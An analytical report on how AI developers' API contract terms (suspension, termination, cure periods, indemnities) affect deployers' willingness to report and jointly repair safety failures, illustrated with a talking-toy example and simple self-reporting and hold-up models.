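# How licence and API termination terms affect cooperation between AI developers and deployers on safety problems

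## Who can fix a safety failure in a product built on someone else's model

A small number of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, train large general-purpose AI models and supply them to others. This report calls these companies developers. Deployers are the companies and public bodies that build the models into products, such as customer-service assistants or talking toys, or use them in their own work. End users are the people who use those products. The contract between a developer and a deployer normally makes the developer's usage policy (a list of forbidden uses) binding, and it lets the developer suspend or end the deployer's access to the model. Developers use this power against misuse. The same contract also applies when a product goes wrong for an ordinary customer, and in that case usually neither the developer nor the deployer has everything needed to fix the problem.

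In one simple case, the toy maker FoloToy ran its Kumma teddy bear on OpenAI's model GPT-4o. The bear told children how to light matches and talked with them about adult topics, according to the OECD incident database entry *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children*, whose summary is labelled "AI generated". FoloToy suspended sales and began a safety review.

A company that builds a talking toy bear on another developer's model has the instructions it gave the model about how the bear should talk, knows that its users are small children, and receives the parents' complaints. The developer has the model and the filters around it, and can compare problems across customers. An explanation of how to strike a match is harmless in a camping app but a safety failure in this toy, and only the toy maker knows that the user is a child. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*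 (2025) argues more generally that nobody can judge the harm a model's behaviour may do without studying the application, but that the application's engineers can learn from analysis of the model what kinds of deviation to look for and why they arise.

The developer's ability to see activity across customers matters most when someone is trying to cause harm. Anthropic's announcement *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) argues that sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and then discarding it will miss the pattern. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes much the same argument. Both companies were explaining their own products, but the point doesn't depend on their word, because a deployer can't see what the same person tried last week on a different deployer's product.

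### The steps of a repair

Either side may detect a failure first. Developers run classifiers, which are programs that sort requests by risk. In November 2026, the criteria for blocking individual users in OpenAI's guide to its safety checks concerned suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, and a toy bear chatting about matches would probably not have met them. The early warning for that sort of failure is a parent's complaint. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises deployers to give users an easy way to report problems and to have a human read the reports. It also recommends that each request include a safety identifier, a code that stands for one end user without naming them. The developer needs that code to tell whether a problem comes from one user or from the product itself, and the deployer needs the developer to tell it about patterns that don't appear in its own logs.

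Someone then has to report the failure. OpenAI directs deployers who notice a safety or security issue to its vulnerability disclosure programme. For requests that its filters have blocked by mistake, OpenAI's support page asks for the exact safety message, the model, the time, the request ID if there is one and a short redacted description of the task. Similar details would be useful in a report of any failure, because they let the developer find the event without receiving the customer's secrets. Developers also notify deployers of problems through warning emails and alerts. How much these contain depends on the data arrangement. Under the private monitoring that OpenAI previewed in August 2026, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity unless the customer chooses to share the content, for example to appeal against a block or help an investigation.

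Diagnosing a safety failure requires information from both the developer and the deployer. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that the cause of an incident may be a combination of the user's words, the model's behaviour, the documents the product fetched and the tools it ran. If a toy bear gives dangerous advice, the model might give that advice to anyone, or the instruction to be a playful friend who never refuses might have made the model less cautious. The deployer can test this by running the same conversation with and without its own instructions. It can't tell whether the developer changed a filter the week before, or whether other customers have had the same problem. The developer can check both, but it needs the full conversation and the product's instructions to know what to look for.

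Many deployers are badly prepared for this step. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), a study of people who build software on existing models, found that these developers were well aware of possible failures but did little about them when choosing a model. They described difficulties including missing infrastructure, scarce resources and barriers to technical understanding and information.

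A failure often has to be contained before anyone has diagnosed it. The deployer can withdraw the product, as FoloToy did, or switch off one feature, revoke a leaked password or delete what the product has stored about past conversations. The developer can block the product's requests. In the process OpenAI describes for GPT-5, an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests first gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set time, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model. With safety identifiers, OpenAI can instead block one person, provided the deployer stops that person from opening a new account, but it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. Without them, OpenAI's rules for its cybersecurity models allow it to revoke access temporarily for the whole organisation. Losing all access makes the failure harder for the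 deployer to repair, because it can no longer rerun the conversation that went wrong.

A lasting fix can be made in the product or in the model. A deployer can rewrite its instructions, limit what users may type, filter the answers, or restrict the product to replies that staff have checked beforehand. Only the developer can retrain a model hosted on its own machines or adjust its own filters. Those changes reach every customer, which helps when the fault is general but is risky when only one product has it. The *Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* lists going back to an earlier version of the model among the standard responses, but an API customer can do this only while the developer still offers that version.

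Both sides then have to test the change. The deployer can supply the conversations that failed, and the developer can run them against the new model alongside tests of its other customers' uses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends feeding lessons from incidents back into evaluations in this way, and it proposes assigning responsibility according to who actually controls the models, interfaces, permissions and application contexts. That is a sensible way to divide the work, but it doesn't resolve the hard cases, because no one party controls a fault that arises from the instructions and the model together.

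Who can restore the service depends on who stopped it. A toy maker that withdrew its own toy can decide when to sell it again. If the developer cut off access, the deployer has to convince the developer that the fault is gone, which requires evidence from inside the product.

### Three routes of supply

How much a developer can see, and what it can switch off, varies with the way the model reaches the deployer.

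On the direct route, the deployer sends requests over the internet to the developer's machines through an API (application programming interface). By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts and answers. Customers that OpenAI approves can have their content left out of the logs (zero data retention), but they are then responsible for keeping their users within OpenAI's policies. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw this arrangement for particular models, with advance written notice, where it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days with its model Claude Fable 5, and many customers in regulated industries objected. In response, Anthropic announced a system in September 2026 that lets customers store the data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's automated monitoring analyses a rolling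 window of traffic and sends flags to the customer's staff, with no need for review by Anthropic's employees. Developers on this route are increasingly relying on automated monitoring of customer traffic, while their employees see less of it. The developer can still block a user, a model or a whole organisation.

When a deployer uses a model through a cloud provider, a third company stands between the deployer and the developer. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, offers models from several developers through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer has no access to logs, prompts or answers. AWS polices deployers' use of the service itself. According to the November 2026 version of its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may email a deployer to ask about its use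 of the service, and may suspend access if the deployer fails to reply or breaks either AWS's terms or the model developer's.

When Claude Fable 5 arrived on Bedrock in June 2026, deployers had to let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported this requirement, and AWS's launch post confirms it. By October, AWS's *Data retention* described that setting as a legacy one that no longer sends anything to a developer. Anthropic can still require human review as a condition of access, but AWS employees carry it out. The developer's engineers therefore can't look up a failed conversation when diagnosing a problem, and they may never see it unless the deployer sends it to them.

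Cloud arrangements also differ in which company runs the model and handles the data. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own Azure machines, keeps prompts and answers from OpenAI, has its own staff review flagged content and may limit a customer's access. According to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, Claude models in the same Microsoft catalogue run on infrastructure that Anthropic manages, and Anthropic processes the data. A deployer has to find out which company holds its logs before it knows whom to ask for help. It may need the developer even if the cloud provider holds them. AWS, for example, advises public bodies that some limits in a developer's usage policy are absolute, but that they can seek the developer's approval or an exception for others.

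On the third route, the deployer downloads the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) under an open-weight licence and runs the model on machines it chooses. The developer can't see or block requests. It can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, and if it ends the licence, the deployer loses the legal right to use the model but its copy still works. Unlike API customers, the deployer can keep one version permanently or retrain the model itself, but it loses the developer's monitoring. Monitoring tends to be lighter even when a cloud company hosts such a model. For example, AWS exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from the retention of flagged traffic that it applies to OpenAI's other models.

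### The contract terms

Five terms describe how a developer may withdraw a model and what happens afterwards. The examples use a hypothetical toy maker that buys access to the model through an API.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | A halt to access while the contract stays in force | The developer blocks the toy's requests until the maker repairs its filter. |
| Termination | The end of the contract and of the rights it gives | The developer closes the account, and the toy maker must find another model. |
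| Cure period | The time a party in breach has to put the breach right before the other may terminate | The toy maker has thirty days from a written notice to stop the forbidden use. |
| Survival clause | The list of duties that continue after the contract ends | The toy maker must still cover the developer's costs if a parent sues over the toy. |
| Change-of-control clause | A term that lets one party end the contract when another company buys the other | A rival of the developer buys the toy maker, and the developer ends the contract. |

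In OpenAI's standard services agreement of May 2025, the thirty-day cure period applies to termination, but OpenAI can suspend access without prior notice where that is reasonably necessary. If a company's product stops working when it loses access, a suspension may cause most of the damage before any cure period begins.

A developer with the power to cut off access to its model can contain a dangerous product within minutes, and a deployer that depends on the model has a strong reason to respond to the developer and repair the fault. But a full repair also depends on information that the deployer often shares voluntarily, such as complaints that only it has received and conversations stored only on its servers. A deployer that expects to lose access may fix the fault without telling the developer, or leave it unfixed.

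## What the standard API contracts say

OpenAI's standard contract with deployers is the OpenAI Services Agreement, which calls the deployer the "Customer". A small company can accept it by clicking a button or by using the service. The agreement took effect on 31 May 2025, according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement*, a notice on OpenAI's developer forum. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' terms, records a December 2025 update that took effect on 1 January 2026.

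That update seems to have left most of the contract unchanged. The six clauses that ConductAtlas quotes from the current agreement match the May 2025 text word for word, and ConductAtlas's machine-written summary lists the same grounds for suspension. The details below come from the May 2025 text and may differ in places from the current terms, because a summary can omit a changed phrase.

### Suspension

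OpenAI can act against one end user or against the deployer's whole service. If an end user breaks the rules or causes what the agreement calls a Security Emergency, OpenAI may ask the deployer to suspend or close that person's account, and may do so itself if the deployer doesn't act promptly. This works for office software, where every employee has a login, but less well for a talking toy bear, because the child using it may have no account to close. Per-user identifiers, which a later section covers, can fill some of that gap. A separate paragraph of the agreement lets OpenAI suspend the whole service without first asking the deployer to act against a single user.

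OpenAI may limit or suspend the whole service if the law requires it, if the deployer violates the agreement or OpenAI's policies, or if doing so is necessary to prevent or end a Security Emergency. As worded, the terms allow this after a single minor policy violation.

The definition of "Security Emergency" extends well beyond cyberattacks. It covers any use by the deployer or its users that might reasonably lead to a security problem, a "credible risk of harm", a violation of someone's rights, or legal liability for OpenAI or anyone else. The harm need not be serious or imminent, and the deployer need not be at fault. A toy bear that tells a four-year-old how to strike a match would fit this definition even if its maker had followed all of OpenAI's advice. A deployer that reports such a failure in detail therefore gives OpenAI grounds to suspend its service, and the agreement offers no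 protection for reporting. OpenAI can also overlook one breach and keep its rights over the next.

OpenAI promises reasonable efforts to warn a deployer before suspending it, but can suspend without notice where necessary. It also promises reasonable efforts to keep the suspension narrow, but this promise refers only to Security Emergencies, so a deployer suspended for an ordinary policy violation has a weaker claim to a narrow suspension.

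The agreement comes closest to requiring joint work on a safety failure in its terms for restoring access after a suspension. Once OpenAI verifies that the deployer has resolved the problem, it will make reasonable efforts to "cooperate with Customer to promptly restore access". The agreement lets OpenAI decide whether the problem is resolved, without setting a deadline or listing the evidence OpenAI will accept. The duty to cooperate also begins only after the deployer has fixed the problem, which is the difficult part. During a full suspension, a toy maker can't test its bear's new instructions on the model. OpenAI could avoid this by limiting the service instead, for instance to a test account that only the toy maker's engineers can use, but the agreement doesn't require it to.

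OpenAI's May 2025 agreement made suspension easier and termination harder than under its earlier *Business Terms*. Under the older terms, OpenAI could suspend a customer for policy violations only if they were "repeated or material", and it promised reasonable efforts to let the customer resolve the issue first. The 2025 agreement has neither condition. However, the older terms also let OpenAI terminate the whole contract on the same grounds as suspension, and they included no promise to restore access.

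### Termination

Either side may terminate if the other leaves a material breach uncured for thirty days, goes out of business or becomes insolvent. OpenAI may also terminate if fees go unpaid, or if it expects an intellectual-property claim that it can't practicably avoid any other way. It has no right to terminate immediately on the ground that a product proved unsafe.

Thirty days is a reasonable time to repair many products, but a suspension can last the whole time, and the agreement sets no limit on its length. The deployer's bills continue during the suspension. Fees are generally non-refundable, and a deployer that promised to spend a minimum amount normally can't cancel that commitment. If the agreement then ends for any reason except the deployer's own termination for cause, the unpaid part is due immediately. A company that had committed to spend $1.2 million and had paid $400,000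 would owe the remaining $800,000 at once, probably when its product has stopped working. A deployer facing that risk has good reason to satisfy OpenAI quickly, and also to keep a minor failure to itself if it thinks OpenAI won't find out.

Termination also affects the evidence available for investigating failures. After termination, OpenAI deletes the deployer's prompts and answers within thirty days, unless the law requires it to keep them or the deployer has agreed otherwise in writing. It may keep content that violated the use restrictions, and after a suspension or termination it may share information about that content where this is reasonably necessary to protect someone from harm. That would allow it to warn another company about a dangerous user. But it would delete harmless conversations, which engineers need for comparison when they look for the cause of a failure. A deployer that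 expects to investigate further should keep its own logs or ask OpenAI in writing to preserve those conversations.

The duties that survive termination mostly concern payment, ownership of intellectual property, indemnities and the limits on liability. The survival list leaves out the duty to report unauthorised access, the promise to help restore service, and confidentiality. A deployer could argue that it and OpenAI must still protect secrets already shared, because that duty arose before termination, but a company deciding whether to send its product's instructions to OpenAI would prefer a clear promise.

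After termination, then, neither side generally has to help the other find out what went wrong. Lawsuits are an exception. If a parent sued OpenAI over the bear and OpenAI wanted the toy maker to cover the cost, OpenAI would have to cooperate reasonably in investigating the claim. Under the *Business Terms*, this cooperation explicitly included preserving and sharing the relevant prompts and answers. The 2025 agreement omits those words, although "reasonable cooperation" may still include preserving and sharing these records.

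The standard agreement has no change-of-control clause. Either side may transfer the contract to a company that takes over substantially all of its business, if it gives thirty days' notice. A developer that wants the right to end the contract when a rival buys its customer has to negotiate that right in an individual contract.

### Challenging a suspension

The agreement has no appeal procedure for suspensions. A deployer that disagrees with a suspension can file a dispute form, and OpenAI and the deployer then have sixty days to settle the matter informally. If they fail, either can start binding arbitration before a single arbitrator. For a toy maker that loses access in early November, arbitration would begin after Christmas. The side that starts arbitration pays the filing fees.

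Either party may still ask a court for an order to stop misuse of the service or infringement of intellectual property, which are the orders OpenAI is likely to want. The agreement has no matching exception for a deployer that needs its access back quickly. A deployer will usually start with OpenAI's support staff, but it has little formal power to speed up their response.

### What the parties must report, and what they may publish

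A deployer must promptly tell OpenAI if it learns of unauthorised access to its account or the service. It has no such duty for harmful answers, injuries to end users or a failed safety filter, so a toy maker would not have to report that its toy bear teaches children to light matches.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November 2026, require deployers to use the API in line with OpenAI's technical documentation. This requirement probably does not oblige deployers to pass users' complaints on to OpenAI, because OpenAI's guidance for deployers only recommends giving users a way to report problems.

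The agreement doesn't require OpenAI to tell deployers much about faults in the model either. OpenAI must notify them of updates that materially reduce what the service can do, and it warrants that the service will work broadly as documented. But it expressly does not guarantee that it will correct defects. If OpenAI discovered that a new version of its model was giving children dangerous advice, the agreement wouldn't specifically require it to tell the toy maker.

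OpenAI's terms limit how it can use the data in a report that a deployer volunteers. It may use the deployer's prompts and the model's answers to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse, but not to develop or improve the service unless the deployer explicitly agrees. Suppose the toy maker sends OpenAI the conversation about matches without giving permission. OpenAI could rely on the conversation to suspend the toy, but it would have trouble justifying its use to retrain the model so that the failure doesn't recur. The deployer's own comments are "Feedback", which OpenAI may use freely, but it isn't entirely clear which rule applies when a complaint quotes a conversation. A deployer that wants the model fixed can avoid the problem by giving explicit permission in its report.

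The use restrictions also create some risk for deployers that investigate a failure themselves. They forbid customers from bypassing safety measures or trying to discover the underlying components of OpenAI's systems. To find out why a bear ignored a filter, an engineer may need to try many ways around that filter. Read literally, the agreement prohibits this and makes no exception for good-faith testing. OpenAI could permit such tests separately, and it would have little reason to punish a customer for testing carefully, but a cautious company might still ask first or test less.

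The ban on publicity makes it harder for other deployers to learn from a failure. Without written permission, neither side may make any public statement about the agreement or its relationship with the other. A toy maker can publish an account of what its bear did, but it would need OpenAI's consent to say that the bear ran on OpenAI's model under this contract. Without that consent, other toy makers using the same model would not learn from the account that the model was involved. OpenAI also needs permission to name the toy maker as a customer. The ban covers only public statements, so it doesn't prevent a private warning to a regulator, although the confidentiality clause could restrict what the warning includes unless the law requires the disclosure.

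### Who pays when a product causes harm

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's costs when an outsider makes a claim against it. The deployer must indemnify OpenAI for claims related to the deployer's application, to its prompts and the model's answers, or to use that violates the agreement, even if the deployer did nothing wrong. For example, if a child is burned in an incident involving a toy that uses OpenAI's model and the parents sue OpenAI, the toy maker has to pay even if the model's behaviour was the main cause, because the claim relates to the toy. OpenAI indemnifies deployers only against intellectual-property claims.

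Two limits apply to what the parties can claim from each other. The agreement generally excludes indirect losses, including lost profits, and it caps each side's total liability at what the deployer paid OpenAI over the previous twelve months. The exceptions to these limits differ:

- A deployer that breaks the use restrictions loses the protection against claims for indirect losses but keeps the cap.
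- Indemnities are outside the cap, so the deployer's promise to cover claims about its product has no upper limit.
- Gross negligence and wilful misconduct remove both limits for either side.

In a hypothetical case, a toy maker has paid OpenAI $50,000 over the past year. OpenAI suspends its access by mistake before Christmas, and the toy maker loses $300,000 in profits. It can't recover those profits unless the mistake amounted to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and it can recover at most $50,000 for any direct losses it can prove. If instead a burned child's parents win $2 million from OpenAI, the toy maker owes OpenAI that full amount plus its legal costs.

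These terms give the toy maker a strong reason to prevent injuries, but their effect on reporting is less clear. The toy maker has reason to report a problem because early help from OpenAI could prevent an injury that would ruin the company. But a report may also lead OpenAI to suspend its access, and the toy maker can't recover the profits it loses if OpenAI is too cautious or too slow to restore it. OpenAI loses little from an unnecessary suspension and can pass much of the cost of an injury to the toy maker. It still has reason to fix the model, since a small toy maker probably doesn't have $2 million to cover the indemnity.

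OpenAI's Service terms, which override the main agreement where the two conflict, contain a different incentive. OpenAI covers deployers against claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property, including copyright. A deployer loses this cover if it or its end users "disabled, ignored, or did not use any relevant citation, filtering or safety features" that OpenAI provides. A publisher highly exposed to copyright claims therefore has a financial reason to leave the filters on and keep records showing that it did. The toy maker benefits much less, because the cover does not apply to claims over burns or bad advice.

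The same clause may discourage some safety work. OpenAI also withdraws the indemnity when someone modifies the output or combines it with products that OpenAI didn't supply. Many deployers use their own software to filter a model's answers. A filter that rewrites an unsafe sentence modifies the output, and one that only blocks answers could count as a combination with another product. OpenAI may not intend to penalise such filters, but a lawyer who read the clause literally would have to warn a client about them. The indemnity also excludes experimental features and the tool that creates synthetic voices from text descriptions, which a maker of talking toys might well want.

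### What the US government gets

Some customers have better terms. On 30 April 2026, the US General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, approved a modified version of OpenAI's agreement. This version removes policy violations from the main list of grounds for suspension and limits a suspension to the time reasonably necessary to address its cause. The drafting isn't entirely consistent, because an addendum still mentions suspensions for policy violations and subjects them to the government's dispute procedure. OpenAI must keep performing the contract during a dispute.

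The financial terms also change for federal agencies, which don't indemnify OpenAI. They promise that their applications won't give rise to claims against OpenAI. Because that promise isn't an indemnity, the ordinary cap on liability should apply to it. OpenAI's liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence has no cap. Termination doesn't make unpaid commitments due immediately.

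The federal package also contains something close to a duty to self-report. Agencies that use the API in OpenAI's environment for FedRAMP, the government's security approval programme for cloud services, must run moderation software. If they detect "notable spikes" in high-severity abuse, they must notify OpenAI and discuss the spikes in good faith. A single dangerous answer wouldn't trigger this duty. The contract's main text also gives OpenAI fewer grounds for suspension than its commercial terms do.

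| | OpenAI's earlier Business Terms | OpenAI's standard agreement, May 2025 | OpenAI's US federal version, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for suspension | Legal requirement; risk of harm or liability; repeated or material policy violations | Legal requirement; any violation of the agreement or policies; Security Emergency | Legal requirement; Security Emergency (the addendum also mentions violations) |
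| Notice before suspension | Reasonable efforts, with a chance to resolve the issue | Reasonable efforts, but none where reasonably necessary | Same as the standard agreement |
| Cure before termination | 30 days for a material breach, but OpenAI could also terminate on the grounds for suspension | 30 days for a material breach | No fixed period; OpenAI must use the dispute procedure and keep performing |
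| Restoration | No promise | Reasonable efforts to cooperate once OpenAI verifies the fix | Same, and the suspension may last only as long as reasonably necessary |
| Appeal | No specific procedure; 60 days of informal talks, then arbitration | No specific procedure; 60 days of informal talks, then arbitration | Federal contract dispute procedure |
| Surviving duties | Confidentiality, accrued payments, liability limits and other terms that survive by their nature | Payment, intellectual property, indemnities and liability limits; confidentiality not listed | Similar list, with confidentiality added and no customer indemnity |

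The federal version is evidence that OpenAI can supply its models with a narrower power to suspend. It is weaker evidence that other customers could get the same terms, because OpenAI's addendum attributes the changes to conflicts with procurement law, and no such law applies to a toy maker.

### Published terms and private contracts

Other large customers may have negotiated their own terms. OpenAI's standard agreement allows this, because a signed order form takes priority over the standard terms and policies if they conflict. An order form could therefore promise ten days' notice before a suspension, or name an engineer who must answer safety reports. OpenAI can generally revise its agreement and policies by giving notice, with thirty days' notice for changes it judges material. Most revisions don't affect an order form that both sides have already signed, but a customer that ordered through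 an automated web page lacks this protection.

xAI also offers an agreement that a representative of each side signs, with the products set out in separate order forms. The published part of such a contract is a starting point, and an outsider usually can't tell how far a particular customer has moved from it. OpenAI's ban on public statements about the agreement helps to keep these differences private.

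Published terms are a good guide to the rights and duties of a small deployer that accepted them online. In a dispute between two large companies, they show only what would apply if the companies had negotiated nothing else. One supplier's terms are also a poor guide to another's, because each developer writes its own contract and cloud providers add their own terms. For example, AWS can suspend a deployer that does not answer its questions, but OpenAI's agreement has no separate clause allowing this.

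A deployer that builds a GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT that other people can use inside OpenAI's own service, gets far less protection than an API customer. Under the November 2026 Service terms, OpenAI may remove a GPT at any time, for any reason and without notice.

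## How the threat of losing access changes what each side does

Suppose the toy maker's engineers find that their bear gives children dangerous advice, and nobody outside the company has noticed. They can make a self-report, which means telling the developer about the failure, or they can keep quiet. Six quantities determine which is cheaper:

- *s* is the chance that the developer cuts off access after a self-report.
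- *L* is what the deployer loses if that happens.
- *H1* is the harm that remains after the two sides repair the fault together.
- *d* is the chance that the developer discovers a failure that the deployer concealed.
- *M* is what the deployer loses if the developer cuts it off for concealment.
- *H0* is the harm if nobody repairs the fault.

Both harm figures count only what the deployer itself pays for, such as claims, refunds and lost sales. On average, reporting costs sL + H1 and silence costs dM + H0. Reporting is therefore cheaper when:

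s < (dM + H0 − H1) / L

The right-hand side is a threshold. If the chance of losing access is below it, the deployer is better off reporting. The table gives the threshold for hypothetical figures. M is larger than L because a developer is less likely to restore a deployer's access later if it has caught the deployer hiding a failure.

| Case | Calculation, in $ million | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
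| L = 2, M = 3, d = 0.2, H0 = 0.5, H1 = 0.1 | (0.2 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1) / 2 | 0.5 |
| L and M double | (0.2 × 6 + 0.5 − 0.1) / 4 | 0.4 |
| d rises to 0.4, with the original losses | (0.4 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1) / 2 | 0.8 |
| The developer gives no help with the repair, so H1 = 0.5 | (0.2 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.5) / 2 | 0.3 |

In the first case, the toy maker reports the problem if it thinks the developer cuts off fewer than half of the customers that report one. If the chance of being cut off is 30%, for example, reporting costs $0.7 million and staying silent costs $1.1 million.

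Doubling both losses represents a deployer that depends more heavily on the model. Such a deployer has more to lose from both discovery and reporting, and these two changes cancel out. But the $0.4 million saving from a joint repair stays the same and is now smaller relative to the losses, so more dependent deployers are somewhat less willing to report.

Better detection, by contrast, encourages reporting, because it makes only silence riskier. With d at 0.4, the toy maker would report even if the developer cut off three in four customers that reported. But detection is probably poor for failures like the bear's, since OpenAI's published criteria for blocking individual users target other risks.

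A full suspension can stop the deployer from testing a repair. If reporting a problem brings no help, the deployer's only reason to report it is fear that it will be discovered.

The toy maker could also fix the bear quietly. If its own filter reduced the remaining harm to $0.2 million, silence would cost only $0.8 million and the threshold would fall to 0.35. That might protect the children who own the bear well enough. But if the fault is in the model, other companies' products that use the model would still have it.

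### What the theory of self-reporting adds

The same choice arises in law enforcement. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modelled people who have caused harm and can confess and pay a fixed penalty or stay silent and risk a larger one. These people confess only if the fixed penalty is no more than the expected penalty for silence, which is the larger penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If an authority sets the fixed penalty equal to that expected penalty, it gets confessions without making harmful acts more attractive.

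In the toy maker's first case, the expected penalty for silence is 0.2 × $3 million, or $0.6 million. If the developer cut off three in ten of the deployers that report, and each of those lost $2 million, the expected penalty for reporting would be the same. The benefit of joint repair would then make reporting the better choice. If the developer were less likely to discover the failure, it would have to treat reports even more leniently.

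API contracts capture only some of the benefit that Kaplow and Shavell find in self-reporting. One advantage is that the authority needn't examine people who have already confessed. This saving largely disappears when officers watch everyone anyway, as police do at the roadside. A developer's automated classifiers work in much the same way, so reports are useful to the developer mainly for what the classifiers can't detect. Early reports can also limit the damage, as Kaplow and Shavell note of toxic spills.

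The other advantage of self-reporting in their model is certainty, because a person who confesses knows what the penalty will be. A deployer that reports a problem under OpenAI's standard agreement no longer has to wonder whether it will be discovered, but it doesn't know how OpenAI will respond. A developer could remove much of that uncertainty by publishing a fixed response to self-reports, for instance that it will restrict only the affected feature and leave a test account open.

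Kaplow and Shavell extend their argument to private contracts, using the example of an employer that is more lenient towards staff who admit to theft. They count dismissal as a costly sanction, and terminating a deployer's access is similarly costly. If a toy maker loses $2 million because its talking bear no longer works without that access, nobody receives the money, whereas a fine would transfer it to another party.

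### Deployers that don't know they have a problem

The example so far assumes that the toy maker knows about the fault. Kaplow and Shavell point out that some people don't report because they don't realise what they have done, like a firm that doesn't know one of its chemicals is a regulated toxin. Many deployers are probably in this position, since the downstream developers interviewed for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* did little about failures when they chose a model.

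The threat of losing access can also give a deployer a reason not to test for faults. Suppose the developer treats a deployer that didn't know about a fault more mildly than one that hid it, so that discovery costs the deployer $2 million instead of $3 million. If the bear has a fault and the toy maker never tests for it, the expected cost is 0.2 × $2 million plus $0.5 million of harm, or $0.9 million. Testing for the fault and reporting it is cheaper than that only if s is below 0.4, but a toy maker that already knows about the fault will report it at any s below 0.5. If s is 0.45, the toy maker would report a fault it had found, but would have been better off not testing.

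Tests cost money and often find nothing, so a developer that wants deployers to look for failures probably has to be more lenient than one that only wants them to report failures they happen to find. Alternatively, it could require testing and treat skipping tests as seriously as concealing a failure.

### The developer's choice

When a developer cuts off a deployer, it stops its model from doing harm through that product, limits its exposure to later claims and warns its other customers. It also loses the deployer's fees and its best source of information about the failure.

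Suppose a toy maker pays a developer $50,000 a year for the model in its talking bear, and reports a fault. The developer estimates a 5% chance that the bear, even once repaired, will lead to a $2 million claim that the toy maker can't cover. The expected cost is $100,000, twice the fees, so on these figures alone the developer would drop the customer. But if the same fault affects 40 other products, and the bear's conversations would help the developer remove it and save $3,000 in expected claims on each, those conversations are worth $120,000. Together with the fees, that makes the toy maker worth $170,000 to the developer, which is more than the expected cost of keeping it.

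But the developer receives much of this information with the report. It could use the conversations to fix the other 40 products and then drop the toy maker anyway, which would leave the developer $50,000 better off than if it kept the toy maker. If deployers expect this, they won't send the conversations. The developer would do better to make a binding promise of leniency before anyone reports than to decide each time. Kaplow and Shavell assume in their scheme that the authority keeps to the penalties it announces.

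A deployer that loses access may also move to a model with weaker safeguards, as some have done. The first developer is then free of the liability, but the children are still talking to the bear and may be worse off. The developer doesn't count this harm, except perhaps as bad publicity.

### Dependence on one supplier

A deployer builds its product around a particular model. It writes instructions that suit the model, tests them and tunes its filters to the mistakes the model tends to make. Much of this work loses its value if the deployer has to switch, so the developer could use that dependence to extract better terms after the deployer has invested, which is known as hold-up.

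The classic account is Klein, Crawford and Alchian's *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). In their example, the owner of a printing press installs it for a publisher that pays $5,500 a day. The next-best customer would pay $3,500, so once the press is in place, the publisher can push the price down to almost that amount. But the owner can also threaten to remove the press. Even if that would break the contract, the publisher would lose so much during the delay that it might pay more to keep the press.

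Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) observe that newspapers generally own their presses but book publishers generally don't, since a book can wait for another printer. A talking toy is more like a newspaper, because it stops working as soon as its maker loses access to the model. An office tool that summarises documents overnight is closer to a book, because the summaries can wait while the deployer switches to another model.

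Under an API contract, the developer could use a safety failure as an opportunity for hold-up. OpenAI's agreement lets OpenAI judge whether a suspended deployer has fixed the problem, and a developer with that power could delay its approval until the deployer committed to spending more. Klein and colleagues drew their examples from industries such as printing, cars and oil, so the examples are evidence that companies are tempted to do this, but not that AI developers do it.

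They expect firms that fear hold-up to pay for standby suppliers and to avoid investments that tie them to one partner. These precautions have mixed effects on AI safety. If a second model halved the toy maker's losses from a cut-off, to $1 million after a report and $1.5 million after concealment, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.7, which would let the company be more open. However, it would have to test the bear on both models, and a small company might test each one less thoroughly. The toy maker would also have less reason to fear the first developer's threats, including the justified ones.

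The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* describes two ways a dissatisfied customer can respond to a supplier: exit (leaving) and voice (complaining in order to change things). In a later article with the same title, Hirschman recalled that he had generally treated exit as no burden, except where a customer felt loyal, and voice as typically requiring time, effort and sometimes money. For a deployer that has built its product around one model, exit is expensive too.

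A deployer's complaint about a safety failure in its own product can lead the developer to end the relationship. A small toy maker that can't easily afford to leave may therefore stay silent, even though the difficulty of leaving might otherwise make it complain more.

Large deployers have more bargaining power. In Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, both exit and voice are costly, but members who have a voice in an organisation's policy get a share of what is saved when nobody leaves. A deployer whose departure would cost the developer millions could use that leverage to negotiate a protected reporting channel. The $50,000 toy maker has little to bargain with, even though its product may be just as dangerous.

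### The case for a credible threat

The argument for a strong termination right is that deployers take more care when they have more to lose. The reporting model supports this, because larger losses raise the expected cost of a failure even if the deployer doesn't report it. Suppose s is 0.45. With the original losses, the toy maker reports a failure, at an expected cost of $1 million. If L and M double, reporting would cost $1.9 million, so the toy maker stays silent, at an expected cost of $1.7 million.

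If a testing programme cut the yearly chance of a failure from 10% to 4%, it would be worth up to $60,000 a year to the toy maker with the original losses and up to $102,000 with the doubled losses. Under the harsher threat, the toy maker has reason to spend more on testing, but it hides the failures that still occur. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many failures the tests prevent and on how much a joint repair would have reduced the harm from the rest.

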